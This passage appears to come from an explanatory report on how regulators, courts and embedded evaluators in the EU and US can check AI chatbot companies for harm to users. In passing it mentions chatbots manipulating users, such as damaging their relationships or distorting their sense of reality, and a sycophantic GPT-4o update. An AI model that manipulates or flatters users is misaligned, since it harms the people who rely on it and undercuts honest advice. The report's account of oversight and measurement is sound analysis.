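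The law may not cover Ruth's chat. It applies only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. But a designation as a search engine might cover only conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web. Ruth asked for advice about her partner, which ChatGPT could give without searching. Claude would have to reach the user threshold separately.

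Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most capable models can show that they comply by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess. They must also keep monitoring a model after its release. The code suggests methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving log analysis, but it doesn't require a particular measurement. It describes manipulation mainly as a threat to large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a company could comply without checking whether its chatbot breaks up users' relationships.

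Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines. This lets the regulator, but not the public, check a company's claims. Companies send their full risk reports to the Commission and publish at most a summary. The outside evaluators that the code requires get access to the model and can test how it behaves (rung 1), but the code doesn't entitle them to see users' conversations.

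In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The answers could fill some of the largest gaps in the published evidence, which contains almost nothing from companion apps. They could also show which companies had never measured the harm.

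But the FTC asked for explanations and documents, not a random sample of chats, so it will depend largely on the companies' own analyses. The public may also wait years for a report. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in 2029.

The largest known release of raw chats to outsiders came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that the vast majority of the chats had nothing to do with the case.

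A sample like this would be excellent for checking rates. If severe reality distortion potential were as common in it as Sharma and colleagues found on Claude, it would contain about 15,000 such conversations, and people could read enough of them to measure a classifier's errors. But the court allowed access only for the lawsuit, so the publishers' experts can't use the chats to study manipulation. The conversations also date from December 2022 to November 2024, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Unlike people who donate their chats to researchers, these users had no say in whether theirs were shared.

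Wagner suggests another legal change, which would protect company researchers who share data or speak openly about how their platforms work. It wouldn't require anyone to hand over chats, and it might have helped the academics who never learned what data they could have requested.

### May the embedded evaluators look at user data?

Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

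It isn't clear whether any of these organisations are allowed to examine users' conversations. Even an employee's access might not include them, because Anthropic's own researchers see only aggregated results when they use Anthropic Insights. METR also saw only aggregated results in the pilot. At OpenAI, access would depend on the scope each organisation agreed. The organisations also specialise in testing models and studying how they work, which is quite different from following what happens to users.

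The evaluators could still check a lot without reading any chats. They could ask for a list of the A/B tests that measured dependence or distress, compare it with what the company has published, and look at the error rates of its classifiers. They could also find out whether the company had asked a random group of users to stop using its chatbot for a week, as Meta did with Facebook, and what happened to those people. What the public learned of these findings would depend on what the company is allowed to redact as confidential.
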